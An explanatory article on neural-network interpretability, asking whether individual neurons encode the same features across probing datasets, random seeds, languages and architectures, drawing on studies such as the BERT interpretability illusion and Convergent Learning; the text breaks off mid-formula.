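# Do neurons encode the same information across inputs, training tasks and network architectures?

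## Neurons, what they encode, and what "the same neuron" can mean

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. A neuron (or unit) is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, often describe a neuron by the inputs that give it a high activation, such as curves, commas or medical text. That description may not fit the neuron for other inputs to the same network. It may also fit no neuron in a second network that started from different random weights or was trained on different data or a different task.

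### Layers, activations and two examples

A neuron usually multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, so its activation is σ(w·x + b). One common σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The incoming weights w determine which inputs activate the neuron, and separate outgoing weights determine how its activation affects later layers. A network's architecture is its fixed plan, which specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are, how they connect, and which σ they use. The training task is the objective, such as classification, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does at the task.

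InceptionV1 is a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into categories. A neuron in such a network is a channel, a single set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image to produce one activation per position. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a family of neurons in one of its early layers that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. They had stronger evidence than a set of similar-looking photographs that activate the neurons. Images that they computed to maximise the activations contained curves, and artificial curves activated each neuron only near its expected orientation. A curve detector that they built by setting weights by hand also behaved much like the original. They allow that some other, rare stimulus might activate these neurons too.

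GPT-2 medium is a language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It has 98,304 neurons, 4,096 in each of its 24 layers, and every neuron has an activation at every token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes one that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

Neither training task includes labels for curves or preceding commas. Researchers arrive at these descriptions after training, typically by running the network on a probing dataset (a collection of inputs used to study the network rather than train it) and inspecting a neuron's top-activating examples, the inputs on which its activation is highest.

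### What depends on the input

The statement that a neuron's meaning "depends on the input" can express three claims that are easily confused. One is the trivial claim that the neuron's activation changes with the input, since a neuron with the same activation on every input would carry no information about any of them. The weights and the function they compute stay fixed across inputs.

Another claim is that the best short description of a neuron may change with the dataset used to probe it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) give an example from BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, each of which they treat as a neuron. For neuron 221 of the final layer, the top-activating examples among questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were statements about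 events that open with a date, and in a sample of novels, they were sentences in which a character takes out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Only the sample changed, not the network, and each sample covers a small part of possible English. This does not yet show that the neuron does different things in different contexts, since all three descriptions could be partial views of one odd but stable function.

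The strongest claim is that the same activation value can carry different information in different contexts. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so a high activation alone doesn't show which of these is present. It is evidence of a car if other neurons in the layer indicate wheels and a road, and of a cat if they indicate fur. The next layer receives all of these activations and can use the combination, but a researcher who looks at one neuron cannot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a language neuron of the same type, which may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens or proper names depending on context. Testing for this dependence requires comparing inputs that produce similar activations in different contexts, and a list of top-activating examples from a single corpus may contain no such pairs.

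Researchers call the cat-and-car neuron polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated features, or properties of the input. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. To count as polysemantic, a neuron must respond to features that are unrelated. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, but Olah and colleagues do not count it as polysemantic, because both cases are dog heads. They looked for a common factor behind the cat-and-car neuron's responses and found none. The images that maximised its activation showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a shape that cats and cars share.

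Superposition is one proposed cause. A layer exhibits superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons, by assigning each feature a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) that overlaps a little with the others. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, others appear faintly present too. This seldom does harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at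 90% it represented all five, as a pentagon.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats polysemanticity and superposition as related but distinct. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can leave some neurons polysemantic even when a network has more neurons than features.

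### Why a neuron's number means nothing in another network

Suppose someone trains BERT a second time from new random weights and looks up neuron 221. There is no reason to expect it to resemble the first neuron 221, because the numbering is arbitrary. Take any layer and swap two of its neurons along with their incoming weights and constants, then swap the matching outgoing weights as well. The next layer now adds the same terms in a different order and gets the same total. In symbols, let W and b produce a layer, let V be the weights that read it, and let P be a matrix that reorders neurons. Then for every input x

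V σ(Wx + b) = (V Pᵀ) σ(PWx + Pb),

because σ acts on each neuron separately and Pᵀ undoes P.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, credit this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of M neurons has M! equivalent orderings. They calculate that a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings and the image classifier ResNet50 about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. For comparison, an upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸². Only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data, determines which ordering a training run ends in. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) notes that the argument extends to the channels of convolutional networks, so it applies to curve detectors too. It also applies to BERT's 768 numbers, provided that every set of weights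 connected to them is reordered to match.

In ReLU networks, the scale of an activation is just as arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activations ten times larger without changing the network's output. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) identifies reordering and rescaling neurons as the main reasons different weights can describe the same fully connected ReLU network.

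Talk of "the same neuron" in two networks therefore needs a matching rule, and the rule has to disregard both position and scale. A widespread choice is the Pearson correlation. Run the same inputs through both networks, and let u and v be the activations of one neuron from each. Then

ρ = E[(u − mean of u)(v − mean of v)] / (sᵤ sᵥ),

where E is the average over inputs and sᵤ and sᵥ are the standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1. Its square has a handy interpretation as a measure of linear prediction: if one predicts v from u with the best-fitting straight line, ρ² is the share of v's variance that the line accounts for. One can also predict v from many neurons at once, with a fitted weight for each, and the share can then be far larger than any single neuron achieves.

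### Two features in two networks

A small example shows how much depends on the rule. Let f₁ and f₂ be two uncorrelated features of equal variance. For example, f₁ could be whether an image contains a curve and f₂ whether it is mostly red, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Network A has one neuron for each feature. Network B also has two neurons, but their activations are (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. There are four equally frequent inputs, one for each combination of feature values.

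| Input | A, neuron 1 (f₁) | A, neuron 2 (f₂) | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red curve | 1 | 1 | √2 | 0 |
| curve, not red | 1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| red, no curve | −1 | 1 | 0 | −√2 |
| neither | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

Every column has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between two columns is the average of their products. For A's first neuron and B's first neuron, that is (√2 + 0 + 0 + √2)/4, or about 0.71. The other three pairings also give 0.71 or −0.71, so a matching threshold of 0.8 would find no neuron in common between the networks. Yet f₁ equals the sum of B's two activations divided by √2, and f₂ equals their difference divided by √2, so a linear map recovers A's neurons exactly. Each B neuron alone accounts for half the variance of an A neuron (0.71² = 0.5), and the two together account for all of it. The gap can be far wider in larger layers. If 64 such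 features mix evenly across 64 neurons, the best single correlation can be as low as 0.125 while the linear map remains perfect.

Network B also shows polysemanticity without superposition, because it has two features and two neurons, and both neurons respond to both features. In this network, context can change what an activation conveys. When B's first neuron outputs 0, the image contains a curve if it is not red, and no curve if it is red.

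So two layers can be the same in at least three ways. They may contain matching single neurons. They may span the same space, which means that linear maps convert each layer's activations into the other's, as with A and B. Or they may place the inputs at the same distances from one another. A and B also match in this way. In both networks, the red curve lies 2 units from the non-red curve and √8 units from the image with neither feature. These distances do not depend on the order of the neurons, which makes them convenient for comparing networks.

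The levels are not ordered from strict to lenient. If a network C has neurons f₁ and 10f₂, both correlate perfectly with their counterparts in A, but the distance between the red and the non-red curve is now 20 instead of 2, while the distance between the red curve and the red image without a curve is still 2. Network B has the same distances as A, but its neurons match A's poorly. Either an exact one-to-one match of neurons or an exact match of distances does, however, guarantee that a linear map, plus a constant, connects the layers.

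Real networks show something like the split between A and B. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) reported that separately trained networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular neurons that span them. A good reason to care more about the space than the neurons is that the next layer begins with a linear step, so its weights can absorb any invertible linear change in its input. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) treats groups of neurons that differ only by such a change as having learned essentially the same thing. The example of A and B does exaggerate how freely neurons can be mixed, because a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately can make the individual neurons a privileged basis, special compared with arbitrary mixtures of them.

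Distances between inputs can also mislead, because they depend on more than the function a network computes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks with one hidden layer and measures how similar inputs are by comparing the activations they produce. Every neuron adds its own term to these similarities, even if its outgoing weights are zero and it has no effect on the output. Adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons in ways that preserve the output can therefore produce two networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity, while networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated ones.

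### The universality hypothesis

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the best-known general answer, the last of three claims they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They suggested that researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features to consult for each new network if the claim held in its strongest sense, but would have to study a few important networks one at a time if it were mostly false.

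"Zoom In" called its own evidence "anecdotal". A couple of low-level features, the curve detectors and a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse pattern on the other, had turned up in several vision architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and residual networks. They had also turned up in models trained on photographs of places as well as on ImageNet's photographs of objects. "Zoom In" also pointed out that neurons can correlate strongly and still encode different features. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate strongly over ordinary photographs. The paper called for a careful characterisation of several features in many models, and then proof that the same weights connect those features.

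The hypothesis is about features, which *Zoom In* treats as directions in a layer and which are only sometimes single neurons. Networks A and B satisfy it for features but not for neurons, so a low count of matching neurons does not refute it. The hypothesis also risks being circular. Elhage and colleagues found no fully satisfactory definition of a feature, so they worked with the definition that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, since a feature that failed to recur in large networks would hardly count as a feature. Claims about measured activations avoid this problem but cover less.

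Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four kinds of universality, each a matter of degree. Two networks may produce the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, hold the same information in their layers, or have individual components that do the same job. They also list what can vary between networks: the model's random seed, size or architecture; the amount, order or content of the data; and the training loss, optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) or later fine-tuning. Two published models usually differ in several of these at once. A curve detector found in both AlexNet and a residual network recurs despite all their differences, but if a feature were missing from one of the two, nobody could say which difference was responsible. Gurnee and colleagues therefore began by changing only the seed, which they assumed to be the smallest change, to get a rough bound on how much similarity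 to expect after larger ones.

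## One network read with different inputs

A researcher can test a description of a neuron without training anything, by giving the same network different inputs. The weights stay fixed, so any change in the description must come from the new inputs or from the method that produces descriptions. The conflicting descriptions of BERT's neuron 221, which involve songs, dates and walkie-talkies, come from the study that made this problem well known.

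### Four corpora and one language model

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through one unmodified copy of BERT: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 sentences from a random sample of Wikipedia and 198,085 from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer outputs for a special token, which researchers commonly use as a summary of the sentence.

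Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, as a test of whether neuron 221 was unusual. A pattern was any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or a sentence length. Some sets held the top-activating sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Others held the top-activating sentences for one of 33 random directions, which mix all 768 numbers with random weights. Another 29 sets held random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

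| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were also fairly strong. When annotators found one, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sentences. Someone who looks at a single corpus will therefore usually see a convincing pattern, but it often doesn't carry over to the next corpus. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after Bolukbasi and colleagues merged those with the same meaning.

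The 80% is based on only five to eight sets of sentences from each corpus. The annotators also differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns, with one recording 0.56 per direction and another 1.6. But they didn't know which sets were random, so eagerness to find patterns can't explain the gap between 80% and 14%.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

One neuron can produce clean but unrelated patterns on different corpora partly because the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's output space. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a linear classifier can identify which corpus a point belongs to with high accuracy. The ten points furthest in a given direction will therefore come from a different region for each corpus.

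Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways such a space could represent a concept. A global concept has a direction in which sentences with the concept become more common from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept has no such direction. For example, sentences about mathematics might lie close together without any direction along which mathematics becomes steadily more common.

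Local concepts are enough to create the illusion. The furthest points in a direction are often close neighbours, and neighbouring sentences in BERT's space tend to resemble each other, so the top ten may share a topic that the neuron does not encode in general. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without one (average score 0.026 against 0.010, p = 0.0004). The difference was not significant at the 5% level in either of the two Wikipedia corpora alone.

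Outliers also contribute to the illusion. In the Quora corpus, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric took 56 of those places. Neuron 221 may therefore seem to encode songs more because of where Quora's song questions lie than because of anything particular to that neuron. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

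They also looked for global concepts, using all the sentences instead of just the top ten. For a given neuron and corpus, they sorted the sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often a given token occurred in each group. They called the pair of neuron and token monotonic if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. Five different counts can come in 5! = 120 orders, two of them monotonic, so the chance rate for one corpus is 2/120, or 1.7%. The test covered the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus.

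Between 23% and 30% of pairs were monotonic within a single corpus, 7% to 11% in two corpora at once, 3% to 4% in three, and 1.9% in all four. The 1.7% chance rate is for a single corpus, so it isn't the right baseline for the 1.9%. If trends in the four corpora were unrelated, about 0.5% of pairs would be monotonic in all four (the product of the single-corpus rates), and only about 0.06% would move in the same direction in all four. In fact, 1.6% moved in the same direction, roughly 25 times as many. So BERT does have some global directions, but most trends visible in one corpus don't hold across all four.

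The tokens that qualified most often were the quotation mark and words such as "can", "is", "are" and "was". Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as a hint that BERT encodes some pervasive concepts globally, such as pronouns and common verbs. Frequent tokens are also more likely to qualify because their counts contain less noise, and the test records only the direction of a trend, not its size.

### How far the BERT result reaches

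The 768 "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's final output vector. Unlike InceptionV1's curve detectors or GPT-2's comma neuron, they do not come directly after a nonlinearity, and a nonlinearity is one of the main reasons to expect individual neurons to be special. The random directions did just as well as the neurons, so the experiment provides no evidence that these axes mean more than arbitrary mixtures of them. The experiment is strong evidence against interpreting a direction from its top examples in one corpus, but much weaker evidence about neurons inside a network's layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too, but they did not analyse those layers fully.

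Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that some neurons may escape the problem. They studied what they call next-token neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models. These neurons do come after a nonlinearity, and their outgoing weights point towards one token of the vocabulary. The score for neuron i is the largest dot product between its outgoing weights and the vector for any token,

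sᵢ = maxₜ ⟨wᵢ, eₜ⟩,

so a researcher can identify a "go" neuron from the weights alone, without a probing dataset. Neo and colleagues give two reasons why such neurons may be more stable. A neuron that promotes one token should do so in any context. They also took their 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a mixed collection that includes books, code and academic writing. They counted the sources in 50 sets of top-activating prompts, and every set drew on at least two parts of The Pile, most commonly four.

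This argument is plausible but indirect. A direct test would compare the top examples from each part of The Pile separately. Neo and colleagues looked only at high activations, and they note that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. Their results suggest that a neuron can have the same effect on the output across varied inputs. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) activates the "number" neuron in phrases such as "peaked at number one", and a different head activates it in "passport number". The description "promotes the token *number*" covers both cases, but a description of the inputs would have to mention both rankings and identification numbers.

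### Two sets of labelled photographs

The same problem arises with images, where researchers often use a program to choose the description. The program needs photographs in which people have marked objects and other concepts. It compares the regions where a neuron's activation is high with the regions marked for each concept. It then picks the concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU), which is the area both sets of regions cover divided by the area at least one covers. Network Dissection is the standard method of this type.

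*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used the same method twice to label neurons in one network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. The first labels came from 19,733 photographs in the ADE20k dataset, and the second from 10,103 in the Pascal dataset. Of the 123 neurons labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different labels. For example, neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other neurons kept similar labels, such as neuron 9, which changed only from "plant" to "potted plant".

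Polysemanticity, such as neuron 239 responding to both pool tables and horses, doesn't seem to explain most of the differences in labels. When Ramaswamy and colleagues scored a neuron on the label from the other dataset, the score was usually below 0.04, the conventional minimum for a match. They suspect that the labels differ because the datasets have different contents. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. A program can also choose only from the labels in its dataset. The original fits were poor too. Neuron 239 scored 0.069 for pool tables and 0.171 for horses, where 1 would be a perfect match. With scores this low, a modest change in the images can change which label scores highest.

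Directions were no more consistent across datasets than neurons. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one direction in the network's activation space with each dataset. Both directions separated images with the concept from images without it reasonably well, but they were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

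Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. This makes sense for learning what a neuron does in normal use, but it leaves open what the neuron does on unusual inputs, where a wrong description may matter most. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs but actually responds to markings that particular hospitals put on their images. If the training and probing images come from the same hospitals, it could be hard to tell which of the two the neuron detects.

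Would a larger probing dataset help? Yan and colleagues derive a guarantee that makes the answer precise. Suppose that a program chooses among K concepts and scores each by accuracy, the share of inputs on which the concept is present exactly when the neuron is active. With n inputs, the following holds for all K concepts at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n ).

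For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.023, and four times as many images would halve it. Other scores need more data when a concept is rare. AUROC, for example, measures how reliably the neuron ranks images with the concept above images without it. Its bound is about 32 times as wide if only one image in a thousand contains the concept.

The guarantee assumes that all the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and "true accuracy" means accuracy on that distribution. With a million more Quora questions, we could measure more precisely how neuron 221 behaves on Quora questions, but we still wouldn't know how it behaves on novels. The bootstrap that Yan and colleagues use to measure stability has the same limit. It resamples the probing dataset many times, finds a description for each sample, and returns a set of likely concepts. The set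 reflects the uncertainty due to a finite sample, but not the uncertainty about which dataset to use.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing claims that a small group of neurons predicts a language model's hallucinations. The protocol includes two separate checks. The first repeats the search for these neurons on at least five resampled versions of the search's training set, and treats an average overlap below 0.7 between the resulting groups as a concern. Overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either group. The second repeats the search on different datasets and models. An overlap near zero in this check suggests that the neurons carry a signal specific to one dataset or model rather than a shared mechanism.

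### Weak and strong activations

A neuron's description can also change on the same dataset if a researcher looks at a different range of its activations. Network Dissection and similar methods usually consider only the top 0.5% of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the logical formula of three labels with the highest IoU. They applied this mainly to the last layer of a ResNet18, using labels from ADE20k.

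In the lowest activation range, 93% of 128 neurons received formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". The method gives the same kind of formula for untrained networks, so La Rosa and colleagues regard these as default labels and call the activations unspecialised. The share of unspecialised neurons fell to 37% in the next range and to almost nothing above that. Activations seem to be unspecialised when they are close to zero. In a DenseNet161 layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative, 95% of neurons were unspecialised in the middle range and only 5% at either end. Strongly negative activations can therefore be as specific as strongly positive ones, and a list of top-activating examples would miss them.

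Above the unspecialised range, some neurons become more specific as their activation rises. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets throughout, but in increasingly particular settings. Other neurons respond to different concepts in different ranges. The labels for neuron 368 include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park, each in a different range. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of neurons to be polysemantic over the full range. For the highest activations alone, they cite a figure of 31% from earlier work by Mu and Andreas.

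The 85% and 31% figures are not strictly comparable, because a neuron counts as having one meaning only if the labels in all five ranges are related, which is harder to achieve than related labels in one range. La Rosa and colleagues also made these judgements by hand and describe them as subjective. In the top range, the regions that match a neuron's formula covered only 22% of its activations on average, so the formula leaves out much of what the neuron responds to there. Still, the result shows that a label from the highest activations describes only part of a neuron's behaviour. The network may use the other parts too, since La Rosa and colleagues observed in preliminary experiments that it uses several ranges when it makes decisions.

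### The same meaning in different languages

The BERT corpora differ in topic, style and sentence length, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the description. Translation allows a cleaner comparison because it changes the wording while keeping the meaning roughly the same. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) used translation to study BLOOM, a family of multilingual language models. They chose 200 concepts, such as *earthquake* and *joy*, and collected English sentences with and without each one. They machine-translated the sentences and, for each language, ranked the neurons by how well their activations distinguished sentences with the concept from those without it.

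In the fully trained model with 560 million parameters, any two languages shared about a sixth (roughly 80) of the 500 neurons that best predicted a concept in each. The model has about 100,000 neurons of this kind, so two random groups of 500 would share only two or three. Most of the top 500 neurons in one language were still not in the top 500 in another, though some may have narrowly missed the cutoff. A neuron that ranks 500th in Spanish and 501st in English, for example, counts as not shared. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was lower in the early layers, which respond more to the words themselves, and in the final layers, which produce tokens of a particular language.

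Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. They took the top 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish, fixed each at its median activation on Spanish sentences with that concept, and let the model write from an empty prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the text was about the concept and mostly in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it was still about the concept but mostly in English. This is better evidence of a shared meaning than overlap alone, because neurons chosen only from Spanish text influenced what the model wrote in English. But the test fixed 500 neurons at once, so it does not establish that any one of them means *earthquake* in both languages.

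*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared six languages in 20 models. Here a neuron is a row or column of a weight matrix, and it counts as related to a language if setting it to zero changes the model's output for sentences in that language by more than a threshold. Neurons related to all six languages are called "shared", and the rest of a language's related neurons are called "exclusive" to it. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation of a model series to the next, along with scores on multilingual tests (an average correlation of 0.92).

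By this definition, a neuron that matters in five of the six languages still counts as exclusive, so the label exaggerates how specialised these neurons are. Chen and colleagues found that removing either group severely damaged the models' predictions, while removing the same number of random neurons made little difference. But their method measures how important a neuron is, not what it encodes, and a neuron could be essential in every language while doing something different in each. The two studies agree that some neurons work across languages and that their share grows, either during training or over generations of models, but only Riemenschneider and Frank's study offers evidence about what those neurons encode.

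### Information within one trial and across many

In all these cases, one stable but complicated function could underlie the different descriptions. A small experiment in *Information Bottleneck in Control Tasks with Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo, 2017) more directly addresses the stronger claim that the same activation can carry different information in different contexts. The experiment used an evolutionary algorithm to produce simulated agents that balance a pole by moving left and right. Each agent sees the pole through seven sensors and has only two neurons between its sensors and its motor units. These are spiking neurons, which build up an internal potential and send out brief pulses.

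Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo measured how much a neuron's potential N reveals about the pole's angle X with the mutual information

I(N; X) = Σ p(x, n) log [ p(x, n) / (p(x) p(n)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of angle and potential. It is zero if the potential carries no information about the angle. They calculated it separately for each of 16 trials with different starting conditions, and then once for all the trials together. In the best agent, and also across the ten best, the pooled value was significantly lower than the values for single trials.

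A neuron's potential can identify the direction a pole leans within each trial, yet carry no information about it when trials are pooled. Suppose that the potential is either high or low and that the pole leans left or right equally often. In one trial, the potential is high whenever the pole leans left and low whenever it leans right, and in another trial this is reversed. Within each trial, the potential gives one bit of information, which is enough to identify the direction exactly. When the two trials are pooled, a high potential goes with left half the time and right half the time, as does a low one. The mutual information is then zero, so the direction can be read from the potential only if the trial is known.

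Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo see two possible causes, which could occur together. The neuron may represent the same angle by different potentials in different trials, or different angles by the same potential. They did not determine which applies, or how the rest of the agent resolves the ambiguity. The estimation method could also account for some of the gap, because estimates of mutual information tend to be too high when data are scarce, and a single trial has less data than 16 trials combined.

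The result also doesn't transfer directly to an image classifier. The two neurons feed back into each other and the agent's movements change what it sees next, so a neuron's potential depends on both the current angle and the history of the trial. In InceptionV1, a neuron always has the same activations for the same image. Language models are in between, because the activation at a token can depend on all the text before it, but the same text always produces the same activation.

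### What a good test of a description requires

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) said that a description of a neuron's inputs should approximate the function from input to activation, so it must identify the inputs that leave the neuron inactive as well as those that activate it. They put 18 ways of scoring descriptions into a common mathematical form and checked whether each could detect a bad description.

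One example is a neuron that activates on pets. The probing dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. A common way to check a description is to see whether it fits the images that activate the neuron most. "Pet" fits all three, but so does "animal", so this check doesn't distinguish the right description from one that is far too broad. The opposite check measures how often the neuron activates when the concept is present, and it gives "dog" a perfect score even though "dog" is too narrow. IoU penalizes both errors, giving 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

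Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. In one they deleted a random half of the correct concept's labels, and in the other they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons, and five of the 18 did: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Looking only at top-activating examples failed because adding labels did not lower the score of any neuron. A popular method for language models, which computes the correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random examples, also failed because adding labels lowered its score for only about 60% of the real neurons.

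By these tests, "questions about the meaning of songs" is too narrow a description of neuron 221's high activations across all four corpora, because it leaves out the dates and the walkie-talkies. It may also be too broad within Quora, if many questions about songs leave the neuron inactive. Neither fault would show up in the top-activating examples from Quora. Oikarinen and colleagues also require that a description be evaluated on different inputs from those used to produce it. This guards against overfitting, but a new set of Quora questions would meet the requirement without including any sentences from novels. A claim about what a neuron encodes in general needs to be evaluated on other kinds of input as well.

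Such an evaluation can overturn a description without any change in the neuron. Let f be the function from inputs to a neuron's activation, D the probing dataset, and C the set of available concepts. The usual procedure returns

ĉ = the concept c in C with the highest similarity between f and c on D.

When Ramaswamy and colleagues switched from ADE20k to Pascal, they changed D and C, and ĉ changed from "pool table" to "horse" while f stayed the same. Training the network again from new random weights changes f. Anyone who labels one network's neurons with ADE20k and another's with Pascal therefore cannot tell whether a difference in labels comes from the datasets or the networks. To avoid this problem, studies that compare networks usually run the same inputs through both. Their results still depend on which inputs they chose, whether they match single neurons or compute similarity scores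 for whole layers.

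## Matching neurons between networks that differ only in their random start

If two networks have the same architecture, training data and task, only the random seed can make their neurons differ. Their layers correspond and have equal numbers of neurons, and there is no obvious reason why a feature would be useful in one network but not the other. This is the most favourable case for finding matches, so it gives a rough upper limit for other comparisons.

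### Four image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early attempt at this comparison in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet to classify ImageNet photographs, starting each from different random weights. Their accuracies were all between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the networks. For each of the five convolutional layers, they calculated the correlation between every channel in one network and every channel in the same layer of another.

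Li and colleagues paired the channels in two ways. One method matched each channel with its most correlated partner, even if several channels shared that partner. The other matched channels one-to-one to maximise the total correlation. For most first-layer channels, both methods picked the same partner. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one pairs were often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of channels to represent the same kind of content. If one network represents human faces with six channels and the other with five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated channel.

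Many channels had no good partner under either method, especially in the middle of the network.

| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

A correlation threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since at that level one channel linearly predicts only 25% of the other's variance. In the first layer, the best correlations were close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. The channels that recurred in that layer included detectors of edges at particular angles and of patches of colour.

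Similar channels in different networks can differ in how strongly they activate. In the second layer, a channel for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar channels in two others averaged about 27. Correlation does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on scale. It can also miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

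### Predicting one neuron from several

A neuron without a single counterpart may still correspond to a small group. To look for such groups, Li and colleagues predicted each channel v in one network from a weighted sum of the channels u₁, u₂, … in the same layer of another. They chose the weights to minimise

(v − Σ wᵢuᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

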